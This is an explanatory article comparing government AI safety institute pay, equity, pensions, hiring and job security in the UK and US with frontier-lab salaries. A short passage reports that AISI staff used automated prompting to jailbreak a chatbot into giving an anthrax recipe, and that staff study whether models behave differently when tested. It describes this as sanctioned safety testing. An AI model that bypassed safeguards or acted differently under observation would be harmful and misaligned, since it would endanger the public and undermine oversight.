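# Taking a government pay cut to work at an AI safety institute instead of a frontier lab

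## What are the government AI institutes, and what does a researcher give up to join one?

Government AI safety institutes test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, study how to make models safer, and report their findings to officials. They need the same researchers as frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models and pay far more. A researcher who could work at either has to decide whether the government job is worth the lost income. The two institutes most relevant to this choice are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a smaller American counterpart, usually called CAISI.

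### The UK institute

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced it that November at a summit at Bletchley Park, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. It describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). That may be out of date, since *AI safety and ARIA governance* (September 2026), a letter from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, places the AI minister in the Cabinet Office and a new department for business, science and trade.

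Much of the work is attacking models to see what they will do. In May 2026 a New York Times reporter watched four AISI staff use an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe for anthrax. The same team had recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. AISI passes such findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. Other staff study whether models notice they are being tested and behave differently, or how far chatbots can shift people's political opinions. AISI also funds outside research, with grants of up to £200,000 per project, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*.

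The other main part of the job is advising ministers, and the institute's leaders have unusually direct access to them. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September 2026 became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Two months later, AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister in their own names (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

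AISI has no regulatory power, and it sees unreleased models because the labs agree to show them. The institute claims "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reports that its researchers do not learn how the top models are trained. If the newspaper is right, a researcher who leaves a lab for AISI loses access to that information as well as taking a pay cut.

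The institute has more than 100 technical staff. DSIT (2025) budgeted £66 million for it in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the following four years, which it described as enough to maintain current operations. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised a further £120 million in October, equal to two years of the planned budget. The New York Times puts the institute's funding at £360 million and compares it with $10 million for the American center "this year". Given the annual budgets, the £360 million can only be a total over several years, so the comparison overstates the difference.

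### The US center

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The older initials, CAISI, are still more familiar.

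CAISI's staff test American models under voluntary agreements with the labs, evaluate foreign models, and are supposed to coordinate other federal agencies on AI risk. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that people regard its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, and names Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's models, as its head of AI safety. Transformer also says that AISI has more than three times as many people, which would put CAISI at only around thirty.

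Published figures for CAISI's budget disagree because they count different things. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts the budget at $10 million a year, the amount Congress appropriates. Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026 because it adds half of a $10 million federal technology fund loan that is spread over two years. The AP reports that Britain's AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget, while Transformer reports almost six times. Both can be right. At roughly $1.33 to the pound, £60 million is $80 million, eight times the appropriation alone, while £66 million is $88 million, a little under six times the appropriation plus half the loan. A House bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, still a quarter of AISI's.

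### What the labs pay

The salary ranges in the labs' job adverts are the best public evidence of what a researcher turns down. Anthropic's advert for *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling* gives a range of £260,000 to £630,000, and the top figure drew attention in London. City AM's *London AI jobs boom as Anthropic salaries hit £630k* reported six research engineering roles at the company with that maximum, which excludes stock options.

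The scaling job is also a poor match for AISI's work because it is about making models more capable, or in the advert's terms, converting computing power into intelligence. Alignment research, which studies whether AI systems behave as their developers intend and how to make them do so, is a closer match. Anthropic's maximum salary for that work in London is much lower than for the scaling job, according to a copy of the advert in Built In's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. OpenAI's *Researcher, Training*, another London capabilities job, has a lower minimum salary than either Anthropic job.

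AISI pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000, so a rough gap is easy to work out.

| London job | Advertised salary | Amount above £145,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, scaling | £260,000 to £630,000 | £115,000 to £485,000 |
| Built In copy of Anthropic advert, alignment | £260,000 to £370,000 | £115,000 to £225,000 |
| OpenAI, training | £170,000 to £445,000 | £25,000 to £300,000 |

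The low ends of the last column probably make government pay look more competitive than it is, because someone a lab would place at the bottom of its band is unlikely to get the most that AISI can pay.

Salary bands also differ between adverts for similar work. Another version of Anthropic's London alignment advert gives £250,000 to £270,000, with a maximum £100,000 lower than the one in the table. An Anthropic advert for model-training work in London has a maximum of £435,000, well below £630,000. A calculation based on a single advert can therefore be out by £100,000 or more.

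In San Francisco, safety jobs pay at least as well as other research jobs. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* pays $350,000 to $500,000. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* pays $380,000 to $500,000 and requires no previous safety experience, while its *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, a job building systems that automate AI research, pays $295,000 to $445,000. Even people at the start of their careers can expect $295,000, based on OpenAI's *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* (2026). All of these jobs also include equity.

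Google DeepMind's base salaries are lower. *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment, DeepMind* lists $174,000 to $253,000 in the US, plus a 15% target bonus and equity. The bottom of that range overlaps with federal pay, so some people who moved from that job to CAISI would lose mainly the bonus and equity. *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026), an advert for a much more senior job, lists $262,000 to $365,000 plus a 25% target bonus. Applicants for that job can choose London, but the advert gives only the US salary range.

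### Equity, and why it is harder to count

A researcher who joins a government institute loses salary every year they stay. They also give up equity, meaning shares or rights to shares given as part of pay, which is harder to value than salary and for senior people is probably the larger loss. The New York Times reports that many AISI staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages. None of the salaries above is close to that, so most of the packages' value must have been in shares and bonuses.

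Lab employees come to own their shares gradually by staying, on a timetable known as a vesting schedule, and lose any unvested shares when they leave. If a grant vests evenly over four years, someone who leaves after two keeps half of it. Companies often also set a minimum period before any shares vest.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over AI safety after four months and left with no shares in the company. He told Axios in *Scoop* that employees have to stay for six months before their stock vests. He kept the equity from his previous job at OpenAI. Coxon was not leaving for a government institute, but if his description of the rule is correct, a researcher who left Anthropic for AISI after four months would also leave without shares.

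Only researchers already at a lab forfeit shares. For someone who turns down a lab's offer, the grant is better counted as lost pay on top of the lost salary. It should be discounted, because the shares may fall in value and the researcher might have left before they vested.

Employees normally keep their vested shares after leaving a lab. But AISI tests the labs' models, and someone who owns part of Anthropic has a financial interest in how Anthropic's models do. Members of Parliament watch for such conflicts. In September 2026, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee objected when Matt Clifford, chair of a public research funding agency, took a lobbying role at Anthropic and meant to remain chair. The committee's chair called it "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by stepping back from particular decisions.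 A new recruit to a testing institute can remove the conflict by selling their shares.

### The Hogarth example

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who cofounded AISI and now chairs it, had backed Anthropic early and sold his stake after joining the institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 The New York Times was reporting that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Hogarth called the choice "expensive" and told the newspaper, "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all."

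It is tempting to conclude that he gave up 225 times his money. He gave up less than that, because of dilution. A company's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. When the company raises money it sells new shares, and the valuation rises by the amount raised even if the price of each share stays where it was. Anthropic has raised a great deal: $30 billion in February 2026 and another $65 billion in May, according to Welcome to the Jungle, a recruitment site. Shares issued to employees have the same effect of spreading the company over more owners. So the return on one early share is the rise in valuation divided by the growth in the number of shares:

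return per share = 225 ÷ (shares now ÷ shares in early 2023)

If the number of shares had grown by half, each would be worth 150 times its old price. If it had doubled, each would be worth 112.5 times as much. In the second case, a stake worth $100,000 in early 2023 would have become $11.25 million, not the $22.5 million implied by the headline multiple. These share counts are only illustrations, but they suggest that the correction is large and that the remaining sum is still enormous.

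Public information isn't enough to calculate Hogarth's own loss. The New York Times reports neither the size of his stake nor the sale price, which may have been above the early-2023 level. He could also invest the proceeds elsewhere, so his loss is the difference between Anthropic's growth and whatever that money has earned since.

The example overstates what a researcher who sells today should expect to lose, because another 225-fold rise from $900 billion would make Anthropic worth about $200 trillion, well above the yearly output of the world economy. A smaller rise could still cost someone who sold a large stake more than many years of salary, while a fall would leave them better off for having been forced to sell.

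### Who does not face this gap

All of this assumes a researcher whom a lab would hire, and many good candidates for AISI would not be hired by one. City AM reports that many insiders think only a few hundred people can build advanced AI systems at scale, and the highest pay bands are aimed at them. The OpenAI advert for agent safety is open to a wider group but still requires strong research engineering. A person with no realistic chance of a lab offer gives up nothing in the adverts above by working for the government.

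AISI recruits from universities and the intelligence agencies as well as from technology companies. Someone from a university post or an ordinary civil-service job may well get a raise, and usually has no lab shares to forfeit or sell. How much recent graduates give up depends on their other offers. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks models' safeguards, went there after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. A graduate making that choice has no equity to lose yet, but one with an offer like OpenAI's $295,000 would still give up a good deal of salary.

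## What does the UK institute pay, and how does it exceed normal civil-service salaries?

AISI pays its technical staff an ordinary civil-service salary plus a technical talent allowance, which nearly doubles that salary at the top of the scale. The allowance is part of monthly pay and staff can spend it as they like, according to the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. But it doesn't count towards their pension, so the same total pay is worth less at AISI than elsewhere in government.

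The scale below comes from the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closed at the end of September 2026. The last column shows AISI's pension contribution, which is 28.97% of base salary.

| Level | Total salary | Base salary | Technical talent allowance | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000 to £75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150 to £35,150 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000 to £95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645 to £47,645 | £13,700 |
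| 5 | £105,000 to £115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380 to £53,380 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000 to £135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395 to £60,395 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,600 |

The higher pay levels may be harder to reach than they look. In June 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* on a team that studies whether models behave differently when observed. The advert gave the same range of total pay, but AISI expected to hire at Level 4, or possibly Level 5 for exceptional candidates. Someone who takes £95,000 instead of the £260,000 minimum in Anthropic's alignment advert gives up £165,000 a year, compared with £115,000 for someone at Level 7. Other teams hire at a wider range of levels, such as the Misuse Red Team, which was open to everyone from junior to principal researchers.

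### The pension

At Level 7 the employer contributes about £21,600 a year to the employee's pension. If the whole £145,000 counted towards the pension, the contribution would be about £42,000, so excluding the allowance costs the employee about £20,400 a year.

AISI's managers get larger employer pension contributions than its researchers because their whole salary counts towards the pension. AISI's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* advert lists a contribution of £23,465 on a salary of £81,000, which is more than a Level 7 researcher on £145,000 receives.

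The standard civil-service scheme promises a pension based on salary and length of service rather than a personal pot of money, so the contribution is only a rough guide to what the pension is worth to any one person. Still, £21,600 is a substantial benefit, and comparing salaries alone leaves it out.

### How this compares with other civil servants

The civil service's standard pay framework for digital, data and technology (DDaT) staff does not cover AISI's technical jobs, on the grounds that these jobs need deep expertise in frontier AI safety.

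The difference is clearest at Level 5, where the base salary of £61,620 is the same as the London starting salary for a Grade 7, a middle-management rank, in DSIT. DSIT's *Lead DevOps Engineer* (2026) advert offered £61,620 to £68,570 in London for someone to lead a public body's cloud engineering strategy. A Level 5 researcher earns £105,000 to £115,000.

Level 6 and Level 7 researchers have a base of £74,605, which falls within the range for the next grade up, Grade 6 (£67,250 to £79,440 in April; DSIT, 2026). Some Grade 6 specialists elsewhere in government earn more than that range, but far less than at AISI. Among the vacancies listed with the DevOps job, an AI architect at the Government Digital Service could earn between £69,675 and £94,002. The Home Office was also advertising for a chief technology officer at £120,000 to £150,000, which is about what AISI pays its best researchers.

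### Frozen since 2024

Total salaries have not changed in at least two years. DSIT's *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024) advert offered £65,000 to £135,000 for Levels 3 to 6, the same as now. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Security researcher* advert, which has the same base salaries as in 2024, already listed Level 7 at £145,000.

Base salary now makes up a larger share of total pay. The Level 7 base rose from £68,770 on the old scale to £71,525 in the June 2026 advert and £74,605 by September, and AISI cut the allowance by the same amount each time. Across the scale, bases have risen by between 8% and 12% while totals haven't changed. Going by these figures, technical staff have gained only a better pension from the civil-service pay rises, worth about £1,700 more a year in employer contributions at Level 7.

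If total pay had risen as fast as base salaries, Level 7 would now pay about £157,000 and the top of Level 4 about £106,000. The loss to inflation is probably smaller than those figures imply. If prices rose by 3% a year, £145,000 in mid-2026 bought what about £137,000 did in mid-2024. Staff can still get a raise by moving up a level or within one, except at Level 7, which is the highest level and has a single salary figure.

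### Who earns more, and who earns less

The £145,000 ceiling does not apply to senior leaders, and AISI has been willing to consider exceeding it for at least one research job. The AI Security Institute's *Research Director* (2025) advert, for someone to run one of its technical teams, said senior technical staff generally earn £105,000 to £145,000 but that AISI would "consider higher salaries" for this role, without specifying how much higher. For comparison, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* (Dunton, 2026) reported a maximum salary of £174,000 for the department's director general for AI, a more senior post than director of AISI.

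Most non-technical staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) are on ordinary civil-service pay. AISI had around 250 staff by spring 2026, and only a little over 100 seem to be technical, so probably more than half the workforce gets no technical allowance. The *People Operations Lead* advert, for a human-resources manager, lists a salary of £54,415 to £64,995, with new entrants expected to start at the bottom of the range. The deputy director in charge of talent and operations, who sits on AISI's executive committee, earns £81,000 to £117,800, and a Level 6 researcher with no management duties can earn more.

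### How AISI hires outside open competition

Departments must normally appoint civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 allows exceptions where the needs of the civil service justify them, and the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, decides what qualifies. Its *Exceptions* guidance lists ten categories, including temporary appointments, secondments and highly specialist skills.

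Departments can usually make temporary appointments on their own authority, but the Commission has to approve them in advance if the salary reaches the minimum for a director, whatever the person's grade. One of the director jobs listed with the DevOps advert started at £100,000, so the rule probably covers everyone at AISI from Level 5 up. Getting approval for each of them would be slow, and AISI was recruiting people used to starting a job about a week after applying.

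In 2024 AISI took this problem to the Commission, and the two piloted what they called Class Approvals. Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the arrangement, which works roughly like this:

1. The department makes a business case. AISI's was that it had to set up quickly to meet an urgent goal, and that people with the necessary AI skills could not be found elsewhere in government.
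2. The Commission approves a class of jobs before anyone knows who will fill them. It sets conditions on the type of role and on how AISI assesses candidates.
3. AISI assesses the candidates. Its usual process for technical jobs is a CV and short statement, one or two skills tests, and two to four interviews, including one with the leadership.
4. AISI appoints the people it wants for a fixed period, without going back to the Commission each time.
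5. AISI reports the appointments, and the Commission publishes the names and job titles of those on director-level pay or above.

The Commission then let DSIT make more of these appointments and has since extended the method to other organisations. It credits AISI's regular reporting for the expansion. This is the regulator's account of its own scheme, so it is likely to be favourable, but outsiders can check part of it using the published names.

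The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 AISI appointments for the six months to September 2025. All are 24-month temporary appointments, and they include research engineers, software engineers, a head of alignment and a chief information security officer. The true number may be higher, since the list omits anyone whose name the government withheld for confidentiality and everyone paid below the Pay Band 2 threshold.

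Fixed terms were normal before then too. DSIT's *UX Engineer* advert of August 2024 offered 12 to 24 months and described the contract as "Temporary (not fair and open)". If the Commission approved an appointment at this level of pay, it must also approve any extension. One of the ten exceptions allows suitable people to be made permanent, but there is no public count of how many AISI researchers have benefited from it. Anyone leaving a permanent job at a lab therefore has reason to ask, before accepting, what usually happens after 24 months.

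### Secondments, visas and vetting

Some people can join AISI on secondment while remaining employees of their home organisation, which could suit an academic who wants to keep a university post. AISI said it might be able to support a secondment even for the Research Director role. Secondees' benefits, including the pension, may differ from those of direct employees, so the table above is not a reliable guide for them. Existing civil servants who applied for the UX job could join only on loan, and had to agree with their home department on the grade they would return to.

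AISI can hire researchers and other technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. Non-technical staff have to meet the civil service's nationality rules, and the human-resources job came with no visa sponsorship.

Security vetting is more likely to exclude a researcher from abroad. Everyone has to pass a criminal record check and a baseline check, and AISI strongly prefers people who could also pass a counter-terrorist check, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK. The highest clearance usually requires ten. Not every role needs vetting beyond the baseline, but someone moving from San Francisco could get a visa and still be unable to do some of the work, so they should settle this before giving notice.

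### Recruitment and retention

The New York Times reports that recruiting is a challenge for AISI, and that some people call working there a government "tour of duty". The phrase suggests a stay of a few years, which fits the 24-month contracts.

There are no public figures for AISI's vacancies, turnover or rejected offers, so it is hard to say how much the pay gap hurts recruitment and retention. The indirect evidence is mixed. AISI has a specialist team that seeks out people at frontier AI companies and start-ups, which suggests that too few suitable people apply on their own. But its careers page has at times shown no open technical roles. That could mean the team was full or the budget was spent, and in either case higher salaries would not have been the immediate need.

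AISI's leadership has changed often. Ollie Ilott, a former director, became the department's interim director general for AI in August 2025. Adam Beaumont was interim director in May 2026, and by November de Zoete and Burnikell were the directors. The careers page also describes Geoffrey Irving as former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as former research director. But not all of these changes were departures. Irving was still advising the team, according to the June 2026 advert, and Ilott moved to a bigger government job.

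Officials can move to a lab quickly. DSIT's head of AI engineering left on 1 December 2025 and joined Anthropic's technical staff the next day, according to DSIT records, on condition that he did not use privileged information from his government work. A deputy director for international AI policy had joined Anthropic in March 2025 under tighter conditions, including three months without contact with the government and a year-long limit on lobbying. Neither is listed in the records as AISI staff. If AISI researchers get similar terms, a researcher's pay cut need not last long, but AISI will find it harder to keep people once their skills are worth more to a lab.

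### Should the government pay more?

The argument for higher pay is that AISI can only check the labs' work if its people are as good as theirs, and the labs pay far more than its salary scale allows. Freezing the scale widens the gap each year. A moderate rise would also be small next to the institute's budget. Giving 100 technical staff another £50,000 each would cost £5 million a year before employer taxes, about 8% of a £60 million budget, or about £6.4 million if the rise counted towards pensions.

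Raising the salaries of 100 people from £95,000 to £260,000, the bottom of Anthropic's alignment range, would cost £16.5 million, more than a quarter of the annual budget, and they would still have no equity. Much of that money would go to people who had already accepted the job at the lower salary.

Fairness to other civil servants is a serious objection too. A human-resources manager at AISI starts on £54,415 and may work just as hard for the same mission as a researcher on twice that. A rise of £50,000 at Level 7 would take a researcher to £195,000, above the £174,000 maximum for the director general. Ministers have also put off recommended changes to the top of senior pay bands until a wider review, according to the UK government's *Guidance on the Senior Civil Service pay award 2025/26*, and a large increase for AI researchers alone would be awkward to defend in the meantime.

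Departments could also misuse exceptions to open competition. The Commission reviewed the practice in 2024 after several such appointments across government drew interest. It was largely satisfied but recommended tighter controls. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request reports 16 appointments by exception in July and August, and says that many of the department's recent ones were technical staff for AISI.

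Civil Service World's *Which departments need to improve their recruitment practices?* reports 234 breaches of the recruitment rules across government in 2024-25, up from 71 the year before. Common breaches included failing to get approval for highly paid exceptions. The Commission attributed the increase to an audit that found breaches departments had not reported themselves, so the figures don't show that abuse tripled, and they don't implicate AISI. They do suggest that the reporting conditions on Class Approvals are worth keeping.

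On balance, a general rise to lab levels looks hard to justify, but there seems to be a fairly strong case for two narrower changes. AISI could raise its totals whenever base salaries rise, so that the scale doesn't lose value. It could also pay well above £145,000 for a few posts where one person makes a large difference. Its research director advert promised only to consider a higher salary. Paying ten people an extra £100,000 each would cost £1 million a year, less than 2% of the budget.

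## What can the US government pay, and how secure is the job?

CAISI can pay a researcher up to $197,200 in 2026, which is within about $5,000 of AISI's £145,000 maximum at $1.33 to the pound. Anthropic's alignment salaries are similar in London and San Francisco, so the gap between government and lab pay is about the same in both countries. The American job is riskier, though, because recruits may have to sell their lab shares and CAISI has had several changes of leadership.

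### How the cap works

The General Schedule sets pay for most white-collar federal employees. It has 15 grades with ten steps in each. Everyone also gets locality pay, a percentage added to their salary that is higher in expensive areas. Federal law limits salary plus locality pay to level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior political appointees.

The limit mostly affects senior people. At the top step of grade 15, base pay is about $164,300. Locality pay would bring that to about $220,000 in Washington and $240,000 in San Francisco, but because of the limit, employees in both cities get $197,200.

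The salary ranges in CAISI's adverts end at exactly this limit. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, a December 2025 notice for an AI research scientist in Washington or San Francisco, gave a range of $120,579 to $195,200. FreshGovJobs' copy of an advert for another technical job two months later, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), gives a range of $121,785 to $197,200. It also misleadingly labels the job GS-12, with base pay of $74,441 to $96,770. GS-12 is the level of experience applicants need, and the job itself is at a higher grade.

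| US job | Advertised salary | Difference from $197,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment | $350,000 to $500,000 | $152,800 to $302,800 more |
| OpenAI, agent safety | $380,000 to $500,000 | $182,800 to $302,800 more |
| Google DeepMind, frontier safety | $174,000 to $253,000 | $23,200 less to $55,800 more |

The labs add equity to all of these salaries. The gap is also wider for anyone who starts below CAISI's maximum. A researcher who took $121,785 instead of OpenAI's early-career salary of $295,000 would give up about $173,000 a year.

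The pension makes up less of the pay difference than it does at AISI. Federal employees qualify for the main pension after five years of service, and the CAISI appointment described below lasts four at most. So someone with no other federal service would get back only their own contributions. The government also pays up to 5% of salary into a retirement savings account, or $9,860 a year at the maximum salary, and employees keep most of that even if they leave early.

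### What NIST's own pay system changes

CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a pay-for-performance system that combines the General Schedule's grades into broad bands. CAISI advertises its technical jobs at band IV (grades 13 and 14) and band V (grade 15).

Within a pay band, NIST can set a starting salary to suit the candidate and give raises for good work. On the General Schedule, someone who starts at the first step of a grade normally needs 18 years to reach the tenth. The NIST system therefore helps a strong researcher in their twenties, but it does little for a senior researcher whose pay is already near the cap, because it doesn't raise the cap.

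### Faster hiring and higher pay

Several other federal powers could help CAISI compete for staff. Most would speed up hiring or let it borrow people, and only two can raise a federal employee's pay above the cap.

| Power | What it permits | Limit | Use by CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-hire authority | Hiring without rating and ranking applicants | Normal pay cap | Yes |
| Fixed-term appointment | Hiring for a limited period | Four years; normal pay cap | Yes |
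| Recruitment and retention incentives | Bonuses for people who are hard to hire or keep | Usually 25% of salary a year; $253,100 in total pay a year | No known use |
| Critical position pay | Higher salaries for posts that need exceptional expertise | $253,100, or more if the president approves | No known use |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Loans of staff from universities, some nonprofits, and state and local governments | Two years, extendable to four | No known use |
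| US Tech Force | Two-year government jobs for technologists | About $200,000 | No known use |

In 2026, CAISI advertised for its Frontier Assessment team under direct-hire authority because, according to NIST, there is a "severe shortage of candidates". The selecting official receives the application of everyone who meets the minimum qualifications, and the usual preference for veterans does not apply. The authority speeds up hiring but does not affect pay.

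A 25% incentive would bring the maximum salary to $246,500. That is still more than $100,000 below the bottom of Anthropic's range, but it would be a substantial raise. CAISI's budget may be as much of an obstacle as the law. Paying the full incentive to thirty people would cost about $1.5 million a year, or 15% of the $10 million that Congress appropriates.

Critical position pay dates from a 1990 law. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central human-resources agency, can approve salaries up to level I of the Executive Schedule, which is $253,100 in 2026. OPM concedes that even this has not kept up with private pay for some exceptional skills. The president can approve higher salaries, but the law limits critical position pay to 800 posts across the government.

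The two limits explain why published figures for the federal maximum differ. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, puts the maximum at around $250,000. That is close to the Level I figure, which a CAISI researcher could reach only with special approval or a bonus.

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a person on loan to the government can stay on their home employer's payroll. A professor could keep a university salary above the federal cap, with CAISI reimbursing the university for some or all of it. Companies can't lend staff this way, so it isn't an option for someone who wants to remain a lab employee. Federal law also forbids outside payment for government work, so a lab can't top up a former employee's government salary.

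In December 2025, ExecutiveGov reported that CAISI planned to bring in experts through guest researcher arrangements and work with nonprofits, as well as through federal hiring. There is no public count of how many have come.

OPM launched the US Tech Force the same month to place about 1,000 technologists in federal agencies. Its salaries, roughly $150,000 to $200,000, are no better than CAISI's, but it could suit an engineer early in their career.

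### The terms of a CAISI job

The Frontier Assessment advert allows CAISI to extend the appointment to up to four years without a new competition. To stay longer, a researcher would have to win another job. The December post was open only to US citizens, which rules out many lab employees whom AISI could hire.

Recruits must pass a drug test. They must also file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and again every year.

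The harshest term is a possible one-year trial period. The job ends after that year unless the employee receives written certification that keeping them "advances the public interest". Many other probation schemes keep an employee unless a manager acts to remove them. NIST can consider the agency's needs and goals as well as the person's performance, so a researcher who does excellent work could still lose the job because priorities had changed.

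In early 2025, the Trump administration planned to fire probationary staff across the government, putting as many as 500 jobs at NIST at risk, according to Fortune (2025). Federal probation typically lasts a year, and the AI institute was so new that most of its staff were still on probation. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Axios (2025) that losing so many technical employees would "gravely undermine" American leadership in AI.

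The institute survived. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced plans to reform it into CAISI (NIST, 2025), and by December it was advertising for researchers. But its survival is only partly reassuring, because there is no public count of how many people it lost in between.

Getting a job at CAISI may now be difficult. At the end of September, NIST's page on CAISI's teams listed neither the Frontier Assessment team nor the Partnerships team as hiring (NIST, 2026).

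### When a recruit has to sell lab shares

Federal criminal law bars government employees from working on a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, or those of a spouse or minor child. Testing Anthropic's next model could well be such a matter for someone who owns part of the company. An exemption for holdings of up to $15,000 covers publicly traded companies but not private ones.

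Some employees with a financial conflict can legally keep their investment. They can stay out of the matters it affects, or ask for a waiver if it is too small to affect their judgment. Neither option is likely to work well for a model tester with a large stake in a leading lab. CAISI has only around thirty people, and a tester who can't work on a major company's models is much less useful to it. An agency can order a sale if staying out of the conflicting work would keep the employee from doing the main part of the job.

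Selling shares that have risen in value normally means paying capital gains tax. An employee who has to sell because of a conflict can defer the tax with a certificate of divestiture from the Office of Government Ethics:

1. The employee applies for the certificate after joining the government and before selling anything.
2. Once the office has issued it, the employee sells the shares.
3. Within 60 days, the employee puts the proceeds into US Treasury securities or diversified funds.
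4. The tax falls due when the employee eventually sells those investments.

Suppose a researcher's shares cost $200,000 and sell for $2 million. Federal tax on the $1.8 million gain, at the top rate of 20%, would be $360,000. With a certificate, the full $2 million stays invested, and the researcher owes tax on the $1.8 million later, plus tax on any further growth.

This benefit is valuable but limited. It covers only capital gains, so a researcher still owes income tax on shares received as pay. Someone who sells before their first day gets no deferral. Private companies often restrict when employees can sell, which could delay the process. The certificate also doesn't compensate for the growth a researcher misses if the lab's value keeps rising, which could be the largest cost.

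### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 Collin Burns left Anthropic to become CAISI's director and lost the job within days. He had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024 and had worked at OpenAI before that.

Weslan Hansen of the technology news site MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had told the Pentagon not to use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Burns had listed Anthropic openly on his LinkedIn profile.

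In the Commerce Department's milder account, reported by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Burns was still being onboarded when the department chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, instead. Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote in a letter to Lutnick (Khanna, 2026) that Burns was removed after four days as leader. The Associated Press, in a report on ABC News, also described the government hiring a director and then firing them within days.

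These accounts may describe the same few days, since a new employee can start work before finishing the paperwork. Either way, Burns had given up his lab job.

Commentators have said that he also gave up a great deal of Anthropic equity. That is plausible but unconfirmed. None of the accounts above reports how many shares he had, what he forfeited, or whether he sold any.

Burns spent about 16 months at Anthropic, longer than the six-month minimum for vesting that Jacob Coxon described. If his grant vested evenly over four years, he kept about a third of it and forfeited the rest. The forfeited part could easily have been worth millions, because Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026. He would have lost future growth on the vested third only if he sold it. If he sold it before starting at CAISI, he also missed the tax deferral.

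An ordinary researcher probably runs a smaller risk than Burns did, because the White House cares more about who directs an agency than about who runs its experiments. Having worked at a lab doesn't in itself disqualify someone. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to work at OpenAI, though he left in 2021, about three years before he joined the government. But before resigning and forfeiting shares, anyone coming from Anthropic should find out whether the White House knows about the appointment and accepts it.

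### A center without a permanent director

CAISI's leadership was unsettled before and after Burns. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 after a year, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Fall, who replaced Burns, resigned in July 2026 after three months.

A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. But in April the department had told Mitchell that Fall would be "the next Director". Khanna cites public reports that the White House forced Fall out too.

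Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. Commerce expected to name a permanent one within weeks, but the AP reported in November that the post was still vacant and that CAISI had lost staff. Two former officials told the AP that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference with CAISI's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

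The turnover matters to a researcher deciding whether to join, even if their own job is safe. A manager who promised them a particular project may be gone before it starts, and the next manager may want different work.

### Proposals to change the pay and the legal footing

The government could get around the pay cap by employing researchers outside the civil service. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new research center that the Commerce Department would fund and an outside organization would run. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages, works this way. The new center could offer researchers terms closer to the industry's.

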